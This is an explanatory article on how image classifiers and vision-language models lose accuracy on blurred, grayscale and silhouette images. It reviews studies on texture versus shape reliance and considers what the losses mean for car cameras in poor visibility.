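# Image recognition failure on blurred, grayscale and silhouette images, and what it means for driving in fog, rain and darkness

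## What blur, grayscale and silhouettes take out of an image

Image recognition is the use of computers to name what a picture shows, and the programs that do this are called recognition models. An image classifier scores every label on a fixed list and returns one. An object detector locates and labels the objects in an image. A vision-language model takes an image and a question in words, and answers in words. All of them learn from large collections of pictures, and all can make mistakes when blur, lost colour, fog, rain, glare or darkness hides part of the information in an image. Any such change is called a degradation, whether it comes from software, the weather, the light or the camera. Its strength on a stated scale is its severity.

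Image degradations made by software are the easiest to study, because the experimenter controls their strength and can compare the result with the clean original. For example, converting a side-on photograph of a red car in front of a hedge to grayscale removes the colour but keeps the brightness, so the paint turns a dull grey while the tyre tread, spokes, door seams and badge lettering remain. Blurring the original by a few pixels keeps the red and green, but it removes the tread, the lettering and the hedge's individual leaves, and reduces the wheels and windows to soft-edged patches. A silhouette, made by filling the car with black and setting it on a white background, keeps the roofline, the bonnet and the bulge of the tyres but removes the hedge and everything inside the car's outline. A person would recognise the car in all three versions. The standard image classifiers of the late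 2010s coped well with grayscale but much worse with silhouettes and heavy blur.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels. Each pixel is three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. The example image in Stanford's CS231n lecture *Image Classification* (2025) is 800 by 600 pixels, or 1.44 million numbers.

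The simplest image classifier computes a score for each label by multiplying every pixel value by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. In the lecture's toy example, an image has four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. Training adjusts the weights until the right label tends to get the highest score. A neural network chains many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between them. ResNet-50, an image classifier that appears in much of the research on degraded images, has about 25.6 million weights. A degradation changes the pixel values and so affects all the sums that follow.

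Raw scores are hard to compare, so a last step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results. In another of the lecture's examples, raw scores of 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog become 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The picture shows a cat, so the classifier has given 0.87 to a wrong label, and nothing in the output indicates the mistake.

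Real classifiers also change the picture before any of this arithmetic starts. According to PyTorch's *resnet50*, the documentation for one widely used copy of the model, the software shrinks the image to 256 pixels, cuts out the central 224 by 224, and rescales the values. If the shorter side shrinks to 256, the crop removes about 43 per cent of the area of an 800 by 600 photograph, and the shrinking removes some fine detail. A tester who blurs the full-size photograph therefore applies a milder blur than the stated width suggests, because a width of 2 pixels at full size becomes about 0.85 of a pixel in the image the classifier receives.

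Accuracy is the share of test images for which the model gives the correct label its highest score. The same ResNet-50 design reaches 76.1 per cent or 80.9 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, depending on which of two training recipes produced the weights. Many of the labels are narrow, and over a hundred are breeds of dog. To compare people with machines, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, therefore added up the scores of all labels within each of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or truck, and took the category with the largest sum as the answer. Blind guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time.

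Since models start from different accuracies, a raw drop can mislead, and researchers often report relative accuracy: accuracy on the degraded images divided by accuracy on the same images undegraded. A classifier that gets 90 of 100 photographs right, and 72 of them after blurring, has a relative accuracy of 0.80. The ratio flatters a model when the list of labels is short, because guessing alone keeps it well above zero. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, use the plain ratio when they compare models with people on one set of images, and a corrected version when they compare datasets. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is the type of network to which ResNet-50 belongs.) The corrected version is

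relative accuracy = (degraded accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

With 16 labels, the classifier above scores 0.79 on this formula. With only two labels, where chance is 50 per cent, the same accuracies of 90 and 72 per cent give 0.55. A published relative accuracy means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it.

The rule for counting an answer as correct can matter as much. Burgert and colleagues accepted an answer only if the summed score for the right category passed 0.5. When they instead took the highest-scoring category as the answer, one ResNet-50's result on the same images, cut into 36 shuffled tiles, rose from 0.28 to 0.36.

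### Colour, texture and shape

In this field, colour means hue and its strength, regardless of where in the picture it appears. Texture is fine, repeating surface pattern, such as fur, brick or tyre tread. Shape is the arrangement of contours. Global shape is the outline and layout of the whole object, such as a car's long body with a cabin on top and a wheel near each end. Local shape is the contours of small parts, such as a wheel arch, a headlamp or a door mirror.

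These definitions are close to the ones that Burgert and colleagues use. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) defines texture more broadly, as any region whose statistics are the same throughout. By that definition, a picture crammed with bottles is a texture, although a single bottle is an object. A full car park photographed from a tower would presumably also be a texture, and a light blur would leave it largely intact. The claim that blur "removes texture" therefore holds for fine surface pattern but may fail for texture in this broader sense.

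### The operations

Converting a photograph to grayscale replaces the three numbers of each pixel with one weighted sum. The formula in scikit-image's *RGB to grayscale*, the guide to a common image-processing library, is

Y = 0.2125 R + 0.7154 G + 0.0721 B

Grayscale conversion gives green the most weight because this matches human perception of red, green and blue better than equal weighting does. The conversion keeps luminance and discards hue and saturation, according to MathWorks' documentation for *rgb2gray*. ResNet-50 expects three channels, so experimenters copy the grey channel into all three.

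Image libraries use different weights to convert colour to grayscale. Kornia defaults to 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114 for red, green and blue. Suppose the car's paint has the values 200, 30, 30 and the hedge behind it 30, 80, 30. With scikit-image's weights, both come out at 66, and the edge between car and hedge vanishes. With Kornia's weights, the paint comes out at 81 and the hedge at 59, so the edge remains. The example is contrived, but it shows that a grayscale image can lose shape as well as colour wherever two surfaces differ mainly in hue, and that the loss depends on a default setting few test reports mention.

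Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weight of a neighbour *x* pixels across and *y* pixels up is

G(x, y) = (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²)

where σ (sigma), in pixels, is the width of the blur and serves as its severity scale. At σ = 2, a neighbour 2 pixels away counts for 61 per cent as much as the central pixel, one 4 pixels away for 14 per cent, and one 6 pixels away for about 1 per cent. The central pixel itself contributes only 4 per cent of its own new value.

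Gaussian blur removes fine detail more than coarse detail. Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern goes from light to dark and back over a given distance. The slats of a grille alternate every few pixels, so they are fine detail with a high frequency. The change from dark car to pale road happens once over a hundred pixels or more, so it is coarse detail with a low frequency. A University of Edinburgh guide gives the removal of high frequencies as one of the main reasons for using the filter. A regular pattern that repeats every *P* pixels keeps a fraction exp(−2π²σ²/P²) of its contrast. At σ = 2, slats 4 pixels apart keep less than 1 per cent of their contrast, a pattern repeating every 8 pixels keeps 29 per cent, and one repeating every 40 pixels keeps 95 per cent. A pattern loses half its contrast when it repeats about every 5.3σ pixels.

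In the generalisation study, Geirhos and colleagues blurred images of 256 by 256 pixels, using blur widths from 1 to 40 pixels. By the rule of thumb, a 40-pixel blur halves the contrast of a pattern that repeats every 213 pixels, so little more than a few smudges can remain. They converted the images to grayscale before blurring, so even their "unblurred" condition lacked colour. They also padded the borders with a uniform grey, which a wide blur spreads into the image.

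A Gaussian blur of 3 pixels followed by one of 4 equals a single blur of 5, the square root of 9 + 16. A photograph that is already soft therefore ends up with more blur than the tester applied. Real defocus also differs from Gaussian blur because an out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into something like a flat disc rather than a bell-shaped smear.

Making a silhouette takes judgement as well as software. For the texture study, Geirhos and colleagues started from 160 colour photographs, ten for each of 16 categories, and chose pictures with a single object on a white background, which made the object easy to cut out. A program then traced the object and filled it with black. They checked every image by hand and corrected some in a picture editor, because no automatic rule can tell that the inside of a car wheel should be black and the hole of a doughnut should not. The car in front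 of the hedge would be harder, because a person or another model would first have to decide which pixels belong to the car, and whether to include its shadow, its aerial and the hedge visible through its windows. Two testers could easily produce different silhouettes from the same photograph.

### How cleanly each operation removes its cue

Grayscale, blur and silhouettes do not cleanly separate colour, texture and shape, so a drop in accuracy under blur does not directly measure how much a model depends on texture. Burgert and colleagues used 800 ImageNet photographs to test how well blur and several alternative filters remove texture alone.

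The texture score is the plain average of two measures, the variance of brightness inside small windows and the share of the image's energy at high spatial frequencies. The shape score is the plain average of how closely the edge map resembles the original's and how well the brightness gradients correlate with the original's. Both scores are 1 for the untouched image. Besides Gaussian blur, the researchers tried a bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness and so tends to preserve edges. They also tried a box blur, which weights all neighbours equally, and a median filter, which takes the middle value of the neighbourhood. To disrupt shape, they used patch shuffle, which cuts the image into tiles, here six by six, and rearranges them.

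| Operation, as Burgert and colleagues applied it | Texture score kept | Shape score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Patch shuffle | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The Gaussian blur, which was meant to remove texture and preserve shape, left about 35 per cent of the texture score and only about 66 per cent of the shape score. None of the smoothing filters did much better. The bilateral filter preserved more shape but left half the texture in place. A drop in accuracy under blur therefore reflects the loss of both texture and contours, and a single blur result cannot separate their effects.

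The scores are rough. Brightness varies a lot within a small window that straddles the car's outline, so a sharp outline counts partly as texture. The texture score also cannot rise above 1, which would hide any detail that the new tile borders add to a shuffled image. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters reduce a cue but never fully remove it, and that the operations can introduce artefacts. They tested for one such artefact by drawing only the tile borders of an eight-by-eight shuffle onto otherwise intact photographs. A ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on these, against 0.07 on the fully shuffled versions, so the lines alone lowered the score considerably.

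This check did not cover grayscale or silhouettes. All four measures work on images that are already grey, so they could not detect a loss of colour, or the loss of an edge like the one between the red paint and the green hedge. A silhouette removes colour, inner contours and background as well as texture, leaving only global shape and any local shape that lies on the outline, such as a door mirror in a front view.

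A silhouette also looks unlike almost anything in a collection of photographs. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the images a model trained on and those it receives later. Geirhos and colleagues name this shift as a confound in their silhouette test. A classifier may fail on a car's silhouette because it needs the missing texture, or because it was not trained on flat black shapes. The same uncertainty applies to strong blur, but less to grayscale, because ordinary photo collections contain some grey pictures.

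### Cameras in cars and black-box tests

In a car, recognizing an object is one of several steps. An object detector locates objects in each camera image and classifies them, for example as cars, pedestrians or cyclists. Tracking software links the detections from one image to the next and estimates how each object is moving, and planning software determines whether to brake, steer or carry on. Some newer systems use a single network trained to do most of this. Degraded images can affect the car's driving less or more than an accuracy figure suggests. The tracker may compensate when the detector misses a pedestrian in two or three images, but if the detector finds a pedestrian a second late, the car may not have enough distance left to stop.

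People outside the manufacturer can rarely look inside that chain, so they have to rely on black-box tests, which use only a system's inputs and outputs, not its weights or code. The generalisation study was a black-box test, even though the networks were public. The experimenters fed in increasingly degraded images, read off the label scores and plotted accuracy against the strength of the degradation. A vision-language model outputs a sentence, so the tester must first decide which wordings count as the right label. In a test of a complete car, the input is usually a real scene in front of the camera, and the output is a warning, braking or nothing.

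## How much accuracy recognition models lose on these images

Blur and silhouettes reduced the accuracy of late-2010s image classifiers far more than they reduced people's. Grayscale barely affected the same classifiers when the labels were broad, but accuracy fell by about 11 points in a later test with 1,000 narrow labels. The vision-language models of 2026 lose only a few points on grayscale images, and more under some kinds of blur. Their scores are harder to interpret, though, because many of their answers stay the same after blur has erased the object in question.

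### Blur

In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) tested whether neural networks fail on blurred photographs because the photographs are too poor for anyone to recognise. They had found in 2016 that blur and noise hurt networks more than other distortions did. They chose ten dog breeds from ImageNet because similar labels make the task hard, and hired 15 people through the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person looked through 25 clear photographs of each breed, practised on other clear photographs, and then named the breed in pictures with blur widths from 2 to 10 pixels. They could still look at the reference photographs during the test. Dodge and Karam dropped the data of one participant who scored 8 per cent in the practice round. The average on clear photographs was 92.9 per cent.

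The networks were VGG16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, each with a new last layer for the ten breeds. They did about as well as the people on clear photographs but much worse on blurred ones. Extra training on blurred copies, with only 25 photographs per breed, did not close the gap. Geirhos and colleagues later trained a network from scratch on a much larger set of blurred photographs, and it beat people on that one degradation.

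People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, whereas the networks lost it faster under noise. At heavy distortion, the networks without extra training assigned most pictures to one or two breeds. People and the networks mostly confused different pairs of breeds.

The test's design inflates the scores, because each photograph appeared first at its heaviest blur and a correct answer there counted as correct at every milder level too. Someone guessing at random among the ten breeds at each of the five levels would score 10 per cent at the heaviest blur but about 41 per cent at the mildest, because one correct guess in five attempts is enough. Dodge and Karam tested the networks the same way, but a network that gives the same wrong breed at every level gains nothing from repeated attempts, while a person who sees a photograph again can infer that the earlier answer was wrong. People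 probably do outperform the networks, but the size of their lead at mild blur is uncertain.

The generalisation study by Geirhos and colleagues was much larger and stricter. It covered twelve degradations in 82,880 trials, a trial being one person naming one picture. Most of the experiments had five or six participants, who chose among the same 16 everyday categories as the networks. Standard networks process an image in a single pass, so the researchers tried to hold people to the same condition by showing each picture for 200 milliseconds and then covering it with random noise for another 200.

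People who saw each image for only a fifth of a second were still much more accurate on blurred images than GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, three standard classifiers of the time. Their lead was also large on noisy and rotated images, but small on low-contrast ones. A driver looking through a wet windscreen usually has longer to look, so the experiment may understate what people can do.

As the pictures got worse, people's answers stayed spread more or less evenly over the 16 categories, while each network increasingly chose just a few of them. In strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture as a bottle. The researchers measured this change with Shannon entropy, which is 4 bits when all 16 categories are chosen equally often and 0 when only one is chosen. An outside tester can use the same measure without knowing any picture's correct label, provided the test set contains equal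 numbers of each category.

For classifiers alone, ImageNet-C offers comparable figures across kinds of blur. It consists of ImageNet photographs with fifteen kinds of software damage, each at five severities. Its score, the corruption error, adds up a model's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. A score of 100 means no better than AlexNet, and lower is better. In the texture study, Geirhos and colleagues include results for a standard ResNet-50:

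| Kind of damage | Corruption error of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Changed brightness | 56.6 |
| Defocus blur | 74.7 |
| Motion blur | 78.0 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 |
| Glass blur | 88.6 |

Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards the scene during the exposure, and glass blur imitates frosted glass by displacing neighbouring pixels. ResNet-50, which came three years after AlexNet, made about 43 per cent fewer errors than AlexNet under changed brightness, but only 11 to 25 per cent fewer under blur. Glass blur had the worst score of all fifteen kinds of damage.

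### Grayscale

Two studies suggest that classifiers hardly need colour. In the generalisation study, networks recognised grayscale and false-colour photographs about as well as people did. In the texture study, four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and the human participants all recognised grayscale copies of 160 photographs as well as the colour originals.

*The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, September 2026) gives a different impression. It tested a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on altered versions of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. An answer counted as correct only if it was the exact label out of 1,000. The relative accuracy in the last column is a plain ratio, not corrected for chance.

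| Version of the photographs | Accuracy (%) | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 73.9 | 1.00 |
| Grayscale | 62.5 | 0.85 |
| Black and white only | 41.4 | 0.56 |
| Edges | 10.8 | 0.15 |
| Silhouettes | 3.3 | 0.04 |

Without colour, this network lost about 11 points, or roughly 15 per cent of its accuracy. Wrong colours reduced accuracy about as much as missing ones. Kihara and colleagues also rotated the hues of the photographs around the colour wheel in ten steps, including the unrotated original, and accuracy averaged 61.8 per cent.

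The labels probably account for much of the difference between the old and new results. ImageNet has separate labels for the Irish setter, a red-brown dog, and the Gordon setter, a black dog with tan markings. A network might score a colour photograph of an Irish setter at 0.6 for Irish setter, 0.1 for Gordon setter and 0.2 for other breeds, and the grayscale copy at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. With 1,000 labels, the network gets the grayscale copy wrong. With 16 categories, the researchers add up the scores of all breeds, get 0.9 for both images and record a correct "dog" each time. Grayscale can therefore change many of a classifier's rankings without changing its result on a test with 16 categories.

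The choice of pictures shifts the result in the same direction. The texture study used only photographs that all four networks had labelled correctly in colour, which left out doubtful cases where colour might have decided the answer. The networks differ too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. A cleaner test would score one network's answers to the grayscale photographs twice, once against the 1,000 labels and once against the 16 categories.

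In road scenes, the accuracy lost without colour should likewise depend on how fine the distinctions are. An object detector can probably tell cars from pedestrians with little colour, because those categories are broad. Telling a brake lamp from a reversing lamp is a much finer distinction and relies mostly on colour.

### Silhouettes and edge drawings

For the silhouette test in the texture study, Geirhos and colleagues used the same 160 objects, whose outlines they had checked by hand. Ten people and the four networks named the objects. The networks recognised far fewer silhouettes than the people did. The gap was wider for edge drawings, in which a program draws thin black lines on white wherever the brightness changes sharply.

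All four networks had classified every original correctly, so their accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Some of the drop might have come from originals that a network had only narrowly got right, where any small change would cause an error. This was probably not the main cause, because the networks still recognised grayscale copies of the same originals. Distribution shift, the confound that the researchers themselves name, is a more serious concern.

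The ResNet-34 scored 3.3 per cent on silhouettes, which looks like a far worse failure. That is about 33 times the 0.1 per cent expected from blind guessing, but still too low for any practical use. Several things besides the network's weakness on outlines affected the score, and the automatic method used to cut out the objects was probably an important one.

Kihara and colleagues made their silhouettes with rembg, a program that removes backgrounds from photographs. It gives each pixel a value from 0 to 255 for how much it belongs to the foreground. The researchers turned pixels above 10 white and the rest black. This low threshold also turns faint fringes white, such as parts of a shadow or the blurred edge of a moving object. They don't describe correcting the silhouettes by hand, which would have been a large job for 50,000 pictures.

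ImageNet photographs are also much less tidy than photographs of single objects on a white background. A photograph labelled "seat belt" may show a driver wearing one, and the program is likely to cut out the driver. Photographs with other labels, such as "valley" and "seashore", may have no foreground object to cut out. In such cases the silhouette may accurately outline the wrong thing, and neither a person nor a network could recover the label from it.

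Narrow labels add to the loss, since an Irish setter and a Gordon setter have nearly the same outline. This network was also given white objects on black, whereas the texture study used black objects on white. Researchers would need to test people on the same cut-outs to tell how much of the loss is due to the network. Testers who report silhouette accuracy should at least check a sample of the cut-outs and state how many still show the labelled object.

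Otsu's method makes the black-and-white pictures by picking one brightness threshold per photograph and turning every pixel black or white. Like silhouettes, these pictures have no colour or shades of grey, but they keep much of the structure inside the object, some coarse texture and the background. The network got 41.4 per cent of them right, compared with 3.3 per cent of the silhouettes. Most of that difference must therefore come from losing the inner structure and the surroundings, or from faulty cut-outs, and not from the lack of grey tones.

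The method may also account for part of the loss on edge images, where the network scored 10.8 per cent. An edge program marks the borders of shadows as well as the rims of wheels, and this clutter may make a car harder to recognise. A person drawing the car leaves out what does not help the viewer. The same network scored 23.7 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch, a separate collection of sketches with the same 1,000 labels, although sketches also lack most of a photograph's colour and texture. The comparison is loose because the sketches show different objects from the photographs.

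Other ways of training the network made little difference to its silhouette score. The best of the eight variants that Kihara and colleagues tested reached 5.4 per cent.

### How the gap to people has changed

The networks in the human comparisons of 2017 and 2018 had learned mainly from ImageNet, whose training set holds about 1.3 million photographs. In 2021 Robert Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with dozens of newer classifiers, some of which had learned from as many as a billion images. The best of them beat people on most of the degraded test sets, with people again limited to a brief glance, but they still made mistakes on different pictures than people did. A tester therefore cannot assume that people still have the large lead on blur that they had in 2018, or that a particular car uses one of the large models that closed the gap.

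### Vision-language models in 2026

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven vision-language models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The 133 degraded settings included 42 kinds of damage, each at low, middle and high severity, and seven changes that are either on or off, such as grayscale, but no silhouettes.

The models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. The 869 MMBench questions used in this test are mostly about what the picture shows. MMMU-Pro covers professional and academic subjects with the help of pictures, in 532 questions with ten options each. On clear pictures, the nine models that answer directly, without writing out long reasoning first, averaged about 88 per cent accuracy on MMBench and 36 per cent on MMMU-Pro.

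Grayscale lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on MMBench and 0.4 on MMMU-Pro. Mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1 and 5.5 points, more than most kinds of damage did at their highest severity. Stronger glass blur did less harm, so testing only the strongest setting would underestimate the problem. On MMBench, the three Qwen3-VL models that answer directly lost 7.0 points at low severity, 5.6 at middle and 4.1 at high, and the three InternVL3.5 models lost 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1. Glass blur rearranges pixels, and Saxena and colleagues suspect that this disturbs the small patches into which these models divide a picture.

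Other kinds of blur had the expected effects. Motion blur lowered the InternVL3.5 models' accuracy by 0.7 points at low severity and 7.3 at high. Strong zoom blur lowered accuracy by 9.7 to 13.4 points, depending on the model family. Gaussian blur, the usual choice in laboratory tests, was not among the five most harmful kinds of damage for any of the nine models at any severity, on either set of questions. A good result under Gaussian blur therefore does not show that a model will do well under zoom or glass blur. The ranking depends partly on the researchers' choice of settings, because no common scale makes "high" zoom blur equal to "high" Gaussian blur.

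When Saxena and colleagues removed the pictures altogether, the nine models still answered about 41 per cent of the MMBench questions correctly, and about 24 per cent of those in MMMU-Pro, where guessing would give 10. Including the picture raised accuracy by about 47 points on MMBench but only 12 on MMMU-Pro. The researchers divide the accuracy lost under each kind of damage by this gain, and call the result the relative corruption error. On this measure, mild glass blur removed about 17 per cent of the gain on MMBench and 45 per cent on MMMU-Pro, although the loss in points was larger on MMBench.

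Models that use pictures more can lose more accuracy when the pictures are altered. On clear pictures in MMMU-Pro, the version of Qwen3-VL-8B that writes out its reasoning scored 50.0 per cent, and the version that answers directly scored 35.2. Their largest losses were 23.1 and 9.0 points respectively, both from changes to the geometry or resolution of the picture. Parameter count did not predict robustness well, since differences between model families did not follow size.

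Phones and cars have limited computing power, which pushes manufacturers towards small or compressed models. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared a compressed model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (7.6 billion weights stored in 4 bits each), with a small one, SmolVLM2-500M (about half a billion weights). On 100 pictures that both models had handled correctly, mild Gaussian blur lowered each model's accuracy by 3 points.

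That equality is weak evidence. In a sample of 100, a loss of three points is only three pictures, and the true loss could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.6 and 8.5 per cent. Erol also reports that storing the weights in 4 bits added 3 points of loss in the larger model, again three pictures. The scoring of image descriptions was lenient, since a description counted as correct if it shared a single content word with the reference description.

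The blur was also weaker than its stated σ of 2 pixels. Erol averaged over a window of only five by five pixels, which cuts off the outer part of the bell curve and reduces the effective σ to about 1.3 pixels. Comparing blur results across studies therefore requires the window size as well as σ.

### Answers that persist without visual evidence

A model can also keep a good score because it was hardly using the picture. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three models for this on 42,078 questions from twelve sets. They blurred each picture in seven steps, with averaging windows from 3 to 61 pixels wide, and report that the outlines of objects are completely indistinguishable at the last step. They also tested the models with grayscale copies and with no picture at all. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

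| Model | Clear | Grayscale | Strongest blur | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0 | 61.1 | 37.2 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1 | 63.7 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 54.7 | 51.8 | 34.8 | 34.2 |

Grayscale lowered these models' accuracy by 3 to 4 points, close to the MMBench result of Saxena and colleagues. With the strongest blur, they scored about the same as with no picture, and the larger Qwen model did slightly worse with the blurred picture than without one. The models could still answer a third of the questions correctly from the wording, the options or general knowledge.

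Zhou and colleagues then counted the answers that matched the answer to the clear picture at all seven blur levels. Averaged over the twelve sets, 32.2 per cent of answers never changed for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 28.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48.1 per cent for LLaVA. Very few of these can be the result of independent guessing, because someone who flipped a coin on a yes-or-no question would match all seven times in only 1 case out of 128.

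Those unchanged answers were about as accurate as the models' answers to clear pictures. For LLaVA, accuracy over all questions fell by 12.4 points from the clear pictures to the strongest blur, while accuracy among the unchanged answers rose by 0.9 points. The rise does not mean that blur helped, because the group of unchanged answers shrinks at every step, leaving a different set of questions.

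Some answers should stay the same when an image is blurred. Heavy blur leaves enough light and colour to show whether a scene is indoors or outdoors, so a model should still be able to answer that question correctly. Zhou and colleagues also allow for this. In other cases the model plainly stops relying on the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hay" at every blur level when asked what some cows were eating, though the correct answer was grains. As the blur increased, its explanations shifted from what the picture showed to what cows usually eat.

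This kind of error also occurs with clear pictures. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of pictures, each an ordinary image and an edited copy with a different number of parts, such as an ostrich with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted the parts correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it counted the ordinary picture correctly, it gave the same number for the edited copy.

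LLaVA lost the least accuracy under blur, 12.4 points against 22.8 for the smaller Qwen model and 28.4 for the larger one, so by the usual measure it is the most robust of the three. Part of this apparent robustness may come from making less use of the pictures, since LLaVA also kept the most answers unchanged and had the lowest accuracy on clear pictures. The easiest way to check is to score the models on the same questions without pictures.

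On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present in a picture, accuracy fell from 92.7 per cent on clear pictures to 56.8 per cent at the strongest blur. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3 per cent of those were correct. By subtraction, only about one in five of the other answers was correct at the strongest blur, far fewer than random guessing would get right. A model that falls back on one answer, such as "no", when blur hides the object would produce this pattern, because that answer is right for every absent object and wrong for every present one. If the fallback is "no", a model asked whether a pedestrian is ahead would be right on an empty road but would miss anyone who was there. This error would barely lower accuracy on a test set made up mostly of empty roads.

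## Why recognition models fail when colour and detail are removed

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for these losses. The first is texture reliance, where a classifier identifies objects mainly by their surface pattern and so fails when blur or a silhouette removes that pattern. The second is reliance on local shape, where a classifier makes little use of how an object's parts fit together. The third is distribution shift, where a classifier fails on blurred pictures and silhouettes because its training data included few of them. More than one explanation can be true of the same model. Most of the experiments used image classifiers.

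### Texture reliance and the cue-conflict experiment

In the texture study, Geirhos and colleagues tried to avoid the distribution shift of their silhouette test by making pictures that look more like photographs but have conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made these with style transfer, which uses the inner layers of a neural network to adjust an image until its layout of contours matches one photograph (the cat) and its texture statistics match another (the elephant skin). These statistics describe which visual features occur together, but not where.

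The experiment used 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures. People and four classifiers assigned each image to one of the 16 everyday categories. People were told to click on the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. A ResNet-50 labelled the ordinary cat photograph "tabby cat", with a score of 71 per cent. For the cat with elephant skin, its top label was "Indian elephant", at 64 per cent, and none of its top three labels was a kind of cat.

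The study's measure of shape bias uses only the answers that name one of the two categories in the image:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Among answers that named either the shape or the texture category, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

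A classifier can do well on ImageNet without using global shape. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that examine an image in small squares and cannot use the relations between distant squares. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right label among its top five for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for the full ResNet-50. A square that small can hold a patch of fur or a short piece of contour, but not the outline of a dog, so the result is consistent with reliance on either texture or local shape.

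Reliance on texture does not explain the losses under blur very well. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures whose original textures they replaced with the styles of paintings, and its shape bias rose from 22 to 81 per cent. If missing texture were the main problem, this network should have recognised blurred images better than an ordinary ResNet-50. It did worse, and blur was the only degradation they compared where it did. Training on the painted pictures may have led it to use crisp edges, which blur also softens.

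### Preferring a cue and depending on it

The cue-conflict experiment measures which cue a classifier follows when two disagree, not how much accuracy it would lose without one of them. A classifier can prefer texture and still recognise objects when texture is removed. Suppose elephant skin adds 5 points to the score for "elephant", a cat's contours add 4 points to "cat", and no other label gets more than 1. The classifier prefers texture, because it labels a cat with elephant skin an elephant. If a filter removes the fur pattern from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still wins with 4 points.

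Burgert and colleagues make this distinction and raise three objections to the experiment's design. First, the texture part of an image also carried colour and pieces of shape, as in a picture that combines a boat with the texture of chairs. Second, texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage in networks that add up evidence from the whole picture. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

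Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People's strong preference for shape may therefore come partly from being unable to identify the textures.

Shape bias also doesn't measure how often a model recognises anything. A model that gets the shape right in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that gets them right in 80 and 20 per cent. Kim and colleagues scored convolutional networks on the cue-conflict images with the full list of ImageNet labels. On average, the top label matched the shape in 4 per cent of images and the texture in 21 per cent, so it matched neither in about three quarters of them.

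They then built a new test from 6,000 pictures in 20 categories. Ten of the categories are easy to tell by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries. They scored each model by how high it ranked the right label. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, which is practically no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. However, the researchers chose categories in which one cue is especially distinctive, so the test mostly measures whether a model can use a clear example of each cue.

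### Reliance on local shape

To measure how much recognition depends on each cue, Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and recorded the relative accuracy. They removed global shape by cutting each picture into nine tiles and shuffling them, and local shape by shuffling 36 smaller tiles. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the larger tiles are about 75 pixels across and can hold a whole wheel, while the smaller ones are about 37 pixels across and may split it. A bilateral filter reduced texture, and grayscale conversion removed colour. Twenty people saw the same pictures for 200 milliseconds each.

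| Relative accuracy after removing | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
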